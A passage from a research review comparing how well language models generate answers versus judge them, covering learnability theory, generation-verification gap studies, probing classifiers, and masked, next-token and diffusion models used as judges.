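Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) found the same dependence on breadth in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They required a generator to eventually be able to produce every unseen valid string and nothing else. Such a generator could also be used to judge new strings, since a new string would be valid exactly when the generator could produce it. For a broad class of generators that includes next-token models, the requirement is impossible to meet whenever the language can't be identified from valid strings alone. If the training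 data also includes strings marked as errors, the requirement can be met for every countable collection of languages.

Partial breadth is much easier to achieve. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a result by Kleinberg and Wei that every countable collection of languages has a generator that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half the language. Half is the most that can be guaranteed, because the generator is not allowed to repeat the examples, and these can make up the other half. A generator can therefore be accurate and fairly broad even when no learner can work out which strings belong to the language.

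### What real text adds

These impossibility results assume that the text contains no errors and no verdicts on errors. Web text contains both. For example, "381 is not the product of 17 and 23" is a correct sentence that marks an error. If a text included a correct verdict on whether each possible string belongs to the language, correct text alone would be enough to identify the language in any countable collection, because any two candidates would differ on at least one verdict, even if one contained the other.

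Real text points out only some errors. Corrections, reviews and refutations deal mostly with mistakes that people often make or care about, and few of them would cover a model's own mistake in a new proof. People who write down a new fact may also not mention that the old one is no longer true. This could be why the models that Davidson and colleagues retrained on changed facts kept confirming the outdated answers.

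Unmarked errors in the text can make learning harder. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, every string is valid except one. If the text is clean, the learner can find the exception by always guessing the first string on its list that hasn't appeared yet. But if the text may contain a single error, the opponent can show every string, and the learner can never tell which one was invalid. With unmarked pairs, the learner can still find the exception despite any finite number of false pairs, because every correct pair must include it. Ordinary text can also be easier to learn from when its errors are less arbitrary. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) cites identification results for text in which every invalid string is within a fixed distance of a valid one.

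### Learning from what never appears

Gold's opponent can delay any string for as long as it likes, so a missing string may still be grammatical. Real text is more like a random sample, in which absence can be evidence of an error. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, apply this to children, who learn grammar although adults seldom correct them. English speakers say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store". A discriminative learner can't learn to tell categories apart if every example belongs to the same one. A generative learner estimates how often each form should appear, so it can detect that one is missing. If people shortened "going to" before a place 30 per cent of the time, the chance of hearing 20 such sentences without "gonna" would be $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008.

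Next-token training can use the same evidence. A model that gave "gonna" a 30 per cent probability in these sentences would lower its loss by reducing that probability. Masked and diffusion training can do this too, because they also fit the frequencies of real text.

The amount of evidence needed to reject an error depends on how often the error could have occurred. Hsu and colleagues measure this by minimum description length, which favours the grammar with the shortest total code for its rules and the sentences heard so far. A rule against "gonna" before places makes the grammar longer but shortens the code for each relevant sentence. In the example above, it saves 0.515 bits per sentence, so a rule that added 50 bits to the grammar would make the total code shorter after 98 sentences. For 17 real constructions, estimates from a corpus of 385 million words ranged from a few years of exposure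 to more than a human lifetime. Hsu and colleagues treat these estimates as a ranking rather than literal times, because they depend on assumptions about the child's existing grammar.

The theory behind this needed a correction. Hsu and colleagues announced that a program could identify any computable probability distribution exactly from enough random samples. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues, 2014) proved that no program can do this, even if the only candidates are coins with computable biases. Vitányi and Chater then proved that identification succeeds with probability one under narrower conditions, such as when a program can list all the candidate distributions.

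Such a list specifies how often each string occurs as well as which strings are valid. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Angluin that if the learner has to cope with every possible set of frequencies, no collection becomes identifiable just because the examples are a random sample. In the integer example, −4 might be valid but so rare that it would be missing from almost any sample.

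Even a model that knew the distribution perfectly could use it to identify the valid strings only if the text contained no errors, which is not the case in the Sydney and Canberra example.

### How much text is enough

Results in the limit don't establish how much text a real model needs. One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples has only two candidate languages, all strings and the strings of even length. The opponent can hold back the odd-length strings for any number of examples, so no fixed number guarantees the right answer.

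Kalavasis and colleagues prove that when examples are drawn at random, the chance of misidentifying an identifiable language can fall almost exponentially as the number of examples grows. However, how fast it falls depends on the unknown distribution. If half of all strings had odd length, the chance of drawing 20 even-length strings in a row would be about one in a million. The same run would be almost no evidence that odd lengths are forbidden if only one string in a million had odd length.

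Kalai and colleagues give a figure for arbitrary facts learned from finite data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many marked errors a reliable detector needs.

### Which objectives supply marked errors

Denoising training corrupts text without any information about correctness, so replacing a random word in a true sentence can produce another true sentence. Like next-token training, it gives the model no signal that an answer is wrong unless the text contains that information.

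Contrastive training is different because it includes examples marked as not real, and these can be errors. But the marks help only if they carry information about correctness. Karbasi and colleagues' impossibility theorem still applies if a program makes the comparison examples from correct text alone, because a learner with the same text could have made them itself. The theorem also applies to an energy-based model that learns to reject its own samples. The extra information has to come from a source that can distinguish correct answers from errors, such as a teacher who marks 381 as incorrect or a calculator that returns 391. A next-token model can learn from the same source if its training text includes the verdicts.

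## How well models judge what they can and cannot produce

In theory, a next-token model could judge better than it produces, as when checking a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem is easier than finding one. It could also produce better than it judges, as when a generator writes only valid strings in a language but can't identify the language. Researchers have measured both abilities many times since 2023, and some results show models judging better while others show them producing better. The result depends on what the model has to judge, what researchers compare that judgment with, and how they extract the judgment from the model.

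### Facts, computation and taste

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap. In the factual kind, a model may fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but correctly confirm that it is Paris. The computational kind arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as with a sudoku. In the aesthetic kind, people admire Shakespeare but couldn't write like him. Language models also sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own, although nobody has an objective measure of which is better.

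The factual kind is the most surprising of the three. A checker can use the rules of sudoku to check a finished grid without knowing how to solve the puzzle, but nothing in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" shows that it is true.

Guessing makes all three hard to measure, because it raises scores much more on yes-or-no verdicts than on open questions. If only one candidate in ten is wrong, a model that always says "yes" scores 90 per cent. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant answer from the model's verification score.

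In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. Their accuracy in judging steps was consistently higher than the share of steps they had got right. But here too, a judge that approved every step would score exactly the share of correct steps. The result therefore shows that the models did better than blanket approval, but not that checking is easier than solving.

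### Better than people at writing, worse at choosing

*The Generative AI Paradox* compared models with people. Its hypothesis was that if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will understand that kind of work better:

$$g(\text{human}) = g(\text{model}) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}) - u(\text{model}) > \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is a score for generation, $u$ is a score for understanding and $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin.

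In the main test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses to tasks from 13 datasets covering dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension, common sense and inference, and answered a multiple-choice version of each task. Crowd workers graded the models' responses and the human-written reference answers, and took the multiple-choice version themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model outscored people on the written responses but scored below them on multiple choice. Both models did so on seven of them.

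On a set of news summaries, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were off topic but only 19 per cent of the time when they contained subtle errors, while people were accurate in both cases.

In a second test, models answered questions about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The study assumed, without measuring it, that people would answer such questions about their own stories almost perfectly.

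None of this shows that a model judges worse than it writes. Suppose people score 80 per cent at writing and 95 at choosing, while a model scores 90 and 92. These scores fit the hypothesis, but the model is still slightly better at choosing than at writing. In the study's image tests, the models were more accurate at choosing pictures than at making them.

The image tests show that models can judge worse than people even when they weren't trained on next-token prediction. Midjourney made the pictures, but CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned by contrastive training, chose among them. Both did worse than people, and OpenCLIP's accuracy dropped from 100 to about 69 per cent when the wrong options were difficult.

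*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) asked models to grade their own correct answers. GPT-4 failed to accept about 7.7 per cent of them, GPT-3.5 18 per cent and Google's PaLM-2 about 4 per cent. PaLM-2's low figure doesn't necessarily show good judgement, since a grader that approved everything would score zero. Every grader sometimes accepted another model's wrong answer to a question that the grader had answered correctly.

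### Answers and verdicts that disagree

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often this happens. They either asked a model for a correct and an incorrect answer and checked whether it could tell which was which, or put the model's answer and an alternative in random order and asked it to choose. A model that always gives the same verdict scores about 50 per cent on this test, whereas a model that always says yes would get a perfect score if it were only asked whether its answer was correct.

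The table shows the percentage of consistent cases in the five tasks for which they report all three models.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Changing one number in a sum to reach a target | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
| Keeping to a persona despite a conflicting request | 52.0 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | 95.3 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting in another style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 |

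Consistency is different from accuracy. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then judges that answer correct is consistent but wrong. An inconsistency also doesn't show whether generation or evaluation failed, because a model asked for an incorrect answer may have written a correct one.

To make a model's answers and verdicts agree more often, Li and colleagues collected cases in which they already agreed and fine-tuned the model on both. Average consistency for Alpaca-30B rose from 60 to 93 per cent. The quality of its answers improved by 16 per cent and the accuracy of its verdicts by 6.3 per cent, although the method used no labels for correctness. The fine-tuning used the ordinary next-token loss, so that loss doesn't prevent answers and verdicts from agreeing.

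Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, set a stricter standard that covers every candidate answer, including those the model would rarely write. For each candidate, they calculated two numbers:

$$l_G = \log\frac{p(\text{answer})}{1 - p(\text{answer})}, \qquad l_V = \log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

The measure of agreement is the correlation between two log-odds over all questions and candidate answers. The first is the log-odds that the model produces the answer, judged by its first token. The second is the log-odds that the model outputs "yes" when asked whether the answer is right.

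Gemma-2-2B, a small pretrained model, agreed that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, its most probable completion for olives was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked if olives are fruit. Across a set of such category questions, the correlation between the model's scores for producing an answer and for judging it correct was 0.76. Much of that came from both scores separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation was 0.55 among right answers alone and 0.45 among wrong ones. On a test of synonyms, the overall correlation was 0.58.

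Rodriguez and colleagues raised the correlation by an average of 0.32 across models and tasks by training models to rank their "yes" verdicts in the same order as their generation probabilities. On the category questions, the correlation reached 0.94, while the score for how well verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones fell slightly, from 97.0 to 93.5. On synonyms, the correlation rose to 0.77, but the model almost lost its ability to produce them. Its score for how highly it ranked correct synonyms fell from 17.9 to 0.02.

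Perfect correlation between a judge's confidence and generation probability may not be a sensible goal, because the judge would then share the faults of raw probability, including a bias toward common phrasings. For example, "mammal" is an unlikely way to finish the sentence about poodles, even though it would be correct, because people usually write "dog".

### Does the gap grow with pretraining?

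Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's verdicts improve its own answers. The model wrote 128 answers to each question and gave a verdict on each. The gap was the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 60 per cent of a model's answers are right and 70 per cent of those it accepts are right, the gap is 10 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 40 points, which gives 25 per cent. (They do this for each question and then average.)

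All their main experiments used pretrained models without post-training, so they are unusually useful for judging what next-token training can do. On two sets of mathematics problems, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because better models make fewer mistakes to catch.

The trend also depended on how the models scored answers. It appeared when they wrote out their reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10. Results were much less stable when the score was the probability of the word "Correct", and even models with 14 or 32 billion parameters sometimes showed no gain or a loss. Almost no scoring method let the smallest models improve their answers.

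More next-token training was therefore associated with better relative judgement, the opposite of what we would expect if the objective harmed judging. However, a model that reasons before scoring may solve the problem again in the process, so some of the trend may reflect better mathematical ability rather than better judgement.

A task that is easy to check in principle, such as sudoku, can still be too hard for a particular model to check. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 2.1 per cent of 288 small puzzles, and using its judgments of its own answers did not improve that rate. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8 per cent, and using its judgments raised the rate by 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen examples of mathematics being checked in pretraining, but not sudokus, so the smaller models lacked the reasoning to apply the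 rules.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, even though the largest model answered 41 per cent correctly. Song and colleagues concluded that verification adds little when the answer depends on having learned a fact.

Post-training can reverse some of these trends. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the answering model is right 60 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the answering model is right 90 per cent of the time, the gain is only 6 points.

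Reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Older models gained more, which fits the results of Song and colleagues. Lu and colleagues think reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

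In a comparison of Qwen models before and after post-training, post-training made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced their generation-verification gap, which is the gain from judging their own answers. It also made them considerably better at judging models from other families. Gains were larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual ones.

### Learning, forgetting and updating facts

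Davidson and colleagues nevertheless found a large gap for facts. To control what models had read, they invented 150 facts about subjects such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and fine-tuned models on those sentences alone, with no questions or verdicts. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

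After every pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, then asked whether it was Hoibalbali, the correct answer, and whether it was a wrong candidate. In every family and at both sizes, models could tell the right cure from the wrong one before they could name it. This gap usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but it never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

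Judging might come first because a model can rank two answers correctly while both are still too improbable for it to write.

When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed quickly, while their ability to recognise it declined slowly and levelled off at a much higher level. That level was higher for larger models and for those trained longer on the original facts.

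Judging became the weaker ability when the facts changed. Models retrained on a new answer switched to producing it but still confirmed both the old answer and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

Commercial models showed similar patterns on real events. When asked for the scores of basketball games from 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50 per cent of the time. When shown a score and asked to judge it, the model confirmed 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 84 per cent. Guessing explains only part of this gap. A model that knew some scores and guessed the rest with even odds would need to know 68 per cent of them to average 84, which is more than the 50 per cent GPT 5.4 could produce. However, a model could also reject some wrong scores by remembering only which team won.

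The gap depended on how widely the facts were reported, as the invented facts would suggest. It closed for earlier years with stock prices, which many sources report, than with basketball scores, and it never closed for lottery numbers. More reasoning barely changed overall accuracy, though it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

The evidence for a multi-verse state in commercial models is less clear. When asked which song held a given place in the American charts, models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later. Outdated facts should cause errors mainly towards earlier weeks. GPT 5.4's errors leaned towards earlier weeks, but Gemini 3 Flash erred about equally in both directions, which looks more like difficulty telling neighbouring weeks apart.

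The controlled experiments fine-tuned already trained models, so they don't show whether a model learning from scratch learns to judge before it learns to produce. All the models were also pretrained on next-token prediction, so the pretraining objective can't explain any of the differences in the study.

Song and colleagues' near-zero gap on trivia is consistent with this because the two groups measured different things. Davidson and colleagues' test only requires the model to recognise a right answer that someone else supplies. Song and colleagues have the model choose among its own answers, so if none of them is right, it can't choose correctly however well it judges.

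For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 difficult factual questions. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9 per cent, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

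### Missing knowledge or a poor readout?

A wrong verdict could mean the model lacks the relevant information, or that the readout fails to extract it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two readouts, text probability and prompted verdicts, on questions about language. For example, a model can show that it knows English grammar by giving "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", or by picking the better sentence when asked.

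Measuring a model's probabilities nearly always worked as well as prompting it, or better, for judging grammar and plausibility and for predicting the last word of a sentence. The two methods also agreed less as the prompt's question moved further from plain word prediction. Models did better when a prompt showed them both sentences being compared than when it asked about each one alone. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

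Three of the six models were GPT models, and the other three were versions of Flan-T5, which was pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. For both types, the models' probabilities generally did better than their answers when asked. The weak link between a model's probabilities and its answers is therefore not specific to next-token pretraining, although Flan-T5 and two of the GPT models had also been post-trained.

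Probability works well for judging grammar because the two sentences being compared differ by only a word, so length and phrasing hardly matter. For facts, Gekhman and colleagues found that an answer's probability was the weakest of three methods, measured by how often each ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Asking the model whether an answer was correct and using the probability of "True" worked better in every setting, and a trained classifier beat both.

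The example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
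| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of writing them puts three of these pairs in the correct order, ranking by the prompted verdict five, and ranking by the classifier all eight. On average, the classifier scored 40 per cent higher than the best other readout, but the advantage ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

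Some failures don't come from the readout. Even when the researchers added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked a right answer first for only 32 per cent of questions. For the rest, the model may not have known the answer, or a better classifier might have found it.

These three models had been through post-training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about pretraining, because most of its experiments used models trained only to predict text. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other subjects, then gave the probability that a proposed answer was true.

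Models' verdicts on their own answers separated right ones from wrong ones, and larger models did this better. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the ability to judge answers improved faster with model size than the ability to produce them. Models tended to find their own answers too plausible, but their verdicts improved when they first saw several of their other attempts at the question.

The models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate when the prompt contained worked examples of the task, and less accurate without them. The examples did less to improve the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so much of that ability was already present after pretraining. The examples mainly helped the models express it as more accurate probabilities.

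*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) looked for similar hidden information in 50 models used as judges, testing them on answer pairs in which the more polished answer is the worse one. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time, which is below chance. A small classifier trained on the same models' internal activity agreed with the labels 84.6 per cent of the time.

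Length alone could explain most of that improvement, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9 per cent on this test. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent when they trained it on shuffled labels. So the models held some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

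The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Across eight sets of answer pairs, the classifier averaged 72.1 per cent and the verdicts averaged 62.5 per cent, after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The verdicts were better on one of the eight, a set of conversations with assistants. The classifier gave no advantage on two further tasks, where judges scored one answer at a time against written criteria. Mukherjee and Sitaram also point out that extracting information from a model doesn't show that the model used it to reach its verdict. Like a trained reward model, the classifier learned from human labels as well as from the network.

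### Finding errors by solving the problem

A capable solver can expose mistakes without acting as a judge. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a program could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. It first appeared to have failed several more, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right.

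The model solved the problems without seeing the experts' solutions or being asked to assess them. When its answers disagreed with the experts', people looked for mistakes. Comparing answers works when a problem has a single answer, but it helps much less with an essay or a proof, where two correct attempts may have little in common.

The result also can't show what next-token pretraining contributed. GPT-6 Astra had extensive post-training and ran at its highest reasoning setting, with software tools and access to the literature. Any of these could account for its accuracy, and the study included no comparable model with a different pretraining objective. Without web access, the model solved 46 problems, and in two of its additional failures it misjudged solvable problems as impossible.

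## Masked and diffusion models as judges

Nearly all the judges described so far began with next-token pretraining, so their mistakes can't show whether another objective would have done better. Comparing them with masked or diffusion models might show this, but the two sides usually differ in at least five ways:

- the loss, which covers every token in next-token training but only the hidden tokens in masked training
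- the direction of attention, which is one-way in next-token models and usually two-way in the others
- the number of parameters
- the amount and kind of pretraining text
- the post-training, which is extensive for commercial assistants and often missing for masked models

The effects of loss and attention are the hardest to separate. If a next-token model could attend to later tokens during training, it could copy each next token from its input. A masked model can attend in both directions because its input leaves out the tokens it has to predict. Changing the loss therefore normally changes the attention too, and a better score for the masked model could come from either change.

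### Matched models on classification

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) compared pretraining objectives using models matched in size, data and architecture. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters on the same English web pages in the same order. A standard run covered 100 billion tokens. Some models learned by next-token prediction, some by masked training with 20 to 50 per cent of the tokens hidden, and some by one followed by the other. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 1-billion-parameter models, with 40 per cent of tokens hidden in masked training.

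| Task | Masked | Next-token |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| Labelling names in a text (three datasets) | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (three datasets) | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieving documents (three datasets) | 80.0 | 78.7 |

The two kinds of model performed about equally on sentiment and names, where a few words are often enough to determine the answer. The masked model did much better when it had to relate two texts in the same input, as a judge does with a question and an answer. Among Kasa and colleagues' classifiers, which had no pretraining, those trained with masking also did better when labels were plentiful.

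However, the comparison put the next-token models at a disadvantage. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with two-way attention, which the next-token models had never used, and gave them at most 1,000 steps to adapt. On MNLI, the next-token model with 1 billion parameters scored below the one with 610 million, which scored 75.5. A larger model trained on the same text should not know less about English, so some of the gap probably comes from the change in attention.

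Next-token models also learned faster at first. After 5,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter next-token model averaged 78.6 on the three classification tasks at the top of the table, against 72.5 for the masked model. By 10,000 steps, the masked model was slightly ahead.

Combining next-token and masked training gave the best results. With 42,000 steps in total, 10,000 of next-token training followed by 32,000 of masked training gave an average of 87.9 on the same three tasks, compared with 87.0 for masked training alone and 83.6 for next-token training alone. In another experiment, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave finished models of both kinds 22,000 more steps of masked training. The model that had started with next-token training reached 88.4, and the one that had started with masked training reached 87.5. This suggests that next-token pretraining does no lasting damage to a model's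 ability to classify.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that conversion works less well. The paper introduced Ettin, a set of paired models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share their architecture and training text, up to 2 trillion tokens, and differ only in loss and attention. On MNLI, the masked model with 400 million parameters scored 91.3 and the next-token model of the same size scored 88.2. This gap of about three points is much smaller than the one in the table above. A masked model with only 150 million parameters scored 89.2, also beating the 400-million next-token model.

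Weller and colleagues then converted the finished next-token models by training them with a masked objective on 50 billion more tokens, or about a third as many for the largest model. The models' MNLI scores hardly changed, and a masked model with 400 million parameters still beat a converted one with 1 billion. Conversion helped more with document retrieval, where the converted 400-million-parameter model scored 41.4 and the masked model of the same size scored 42.2.

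Weller and colleagues suggest that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' result depended on their smaller training runs. Next-token training gets a signal from every token, so it extracts more from a limited amount of text, but this advantage fades as the amount of text grows. The length of the conversion may matter too. Only Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried a long one, with 22,000 extra steps that lengthened the original training by about half. Ettin's conversion added only about 2.5 per cent. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues stopped after 2,000 extra steps, their converted model also trailed, 85.4 to 87.1, so both studies found that a brief conversion leaves a gap.

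The researchers also tried conversion in the other direction, giving the largest masked model some next-token training so that it could write. They compared it with the model trained only on next-token prediction. The converted model scored 37.0 per cent on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against 27.0 for the next-token model. On GSM8K, where a model has to write out solutions to arithmetic word problems, it scored 18.9 per cent against 32.0. The model with masked pretraining was better at choosing answers but worse at producing them, which is closer to the original suspicion. But this is one pair of models, and guessing would give 25 per cent on MMLU, so the next-token model may have been too small to cope with the multiple-choice format.

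### Separating attention from the loss

A network can use either kind of attention if its training included both. In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) made this possible by having the network predict each hidden token from the position just before it, as a next-token model does. They trained networks with 119 million parameters on about 100 million words, varied the share of each objective, and fine-tuned each network on MNLI twice, once with each kind of attention.

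| Pretraining | One-way attention | Two-way attention |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| Half next-token, half masked | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Masked only | 80.5 | 84.1 |

Masked pretraining beat next-token pretraining by only 1 point with one-way attention but by 3.9 points with two-way attention, so most of the masked model's advantage depended on attending to later tokens. Two-way attention added only 0.7 points to the network pretrained without it, so switching it on afterwards is a poor substitute for pretraining with it.

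The loss itself also had some effect. Among networks fine-tuned with one-way attention, the half-and-half one did best, although it had seen less next-token training than the next-token one. Charpentier and Samuel found a similar pattern when networks picked the grammatical sentence from a pair without any fine-tuning. With one-way attention, the half-and-half network chose correctly 79.2 per cent of the time and the next-token one 76.6. With two-way attention, the masked network reached 84.3, and one with an eighth of next-token training reached 84.8. The two-way scores were also calculated differently, because a score that uses the words on both sides is not the probability of the sentence.

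Judging grammar or inference is much simpler than deciding whether a long answer is right. It also requires little of the knowledge and problem-solving ability needed to judge mathematics or code.

### A masked model as a reward model

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained ModernBERT, a recent masked model, to judge answers, using versions with 150 million and 400 million parameters. Each input contained an instruction, the question, two candidate answers and a sentence stating which answer was better, with the answer's number left blank. The model learned from preference data to fill in the number. This worked much better than adding an output layer for the whole text or labelling each token as part of a good or bad answer.

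The results are for RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three masked specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One masked model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, a next-token reward model | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
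| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

The masked specialists match a model 175 times their size on mathematics and code, but the comparison favours them in two ways. They saw both answers together, while the official test has a reward model score each answer separately. Seeing both lets a model look for the point where they differ, which may be much easier than rating one solution alone. Each specialist also handled only one subject, so their reported results combine three models. The single model trained on all three subjects lost 14.5 points on reasoning and fell below even the 150-million-parameter specialists' overall score of 78.4.

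The DeBERTa reward model in the last row is the same size and also attends in both directions, but it did worse than chance on reasoning, so two-way attention by itself is not enough to credit for good judging. Training data and readout evidently matter a great deal. Pan raised the chat score to 83.9 by first training on ordinary conversations, which suggests that some of the remaining gap came from missing post-training. The study shows that a masked model can be a good judge, but not that masking was the reason, because it had no next-token model of the same size with the same preference data and the same view of both answers.

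Masked pretraining does not guarantee a good judge. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, asked the original BERT to fill in answers to easy school science questions with the options in view. It was right only 11 per cent of the time, mostly because its output matched none of the options. Scoring each option by pseudolikelihood did not reveal much more ability, so the way its answers were read out was not the main problem. After training on such questions, BERT reached 28.2 per cent and RoBERTa-large 44.2. BERT-large, a masked model about the same size as RoBERTa-large, was only modestly better than BERT, so something else in pretraining must explain the large difference between the two larger models.

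### Diffusion judges

Diffusion models are a more realistic test because some are now large enough, and have enough post-training, to work as ordinary judges. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* paired each of three diffusion models with a next-token model of similar capability. All six were prompted for verdicts or ratings, so the comparison did not rely on noisy estimates of diffusion likelihood.

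To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the judges' preferences on 120 pairs of answers with those of five people, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual judges scored between 0.21 and 0.32, while the people averaged 0.34 when compared with one another. The diffusion judges averaged 0.003 below the next-token judges, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.042 to +0.045. The test can therefore rule out a difference much above 0.05, but that is about half the gap between the best judge and the worst, and the 120 pairs came from only 20 prompts.

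The other two measures, consistency and robustness, did not depend on human opinion. Consistency is how often a judge gave the same verdict when asked the same thing twice. Robustness is how often it responded properly to a change in the input, usually by keeping its verdict. The changes included swapping the order of the answers, adding a fake citation and claiming that most people preferred one answer. The figures below are the diffusion judge's lead in each pair, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

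| Diffusion judge | Next-token judge | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury-2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.124 | +0.127 |
| LLaDA-2.1-flash | Nemotron-3-Super | +0.009 | +0.012 |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | +0.014 | +0.002 |

The diffusion judges' average lead in consistency was 0.049, but most of it came from the first pair. That pair's next-token judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 116 of 438 repeated comparisons in one test. Without that model, the lead shrank to 0.009, with an interval that included zero. One unusually inconsistent next-token judge explains these figures at least as well as a general benefit of diffusion does.

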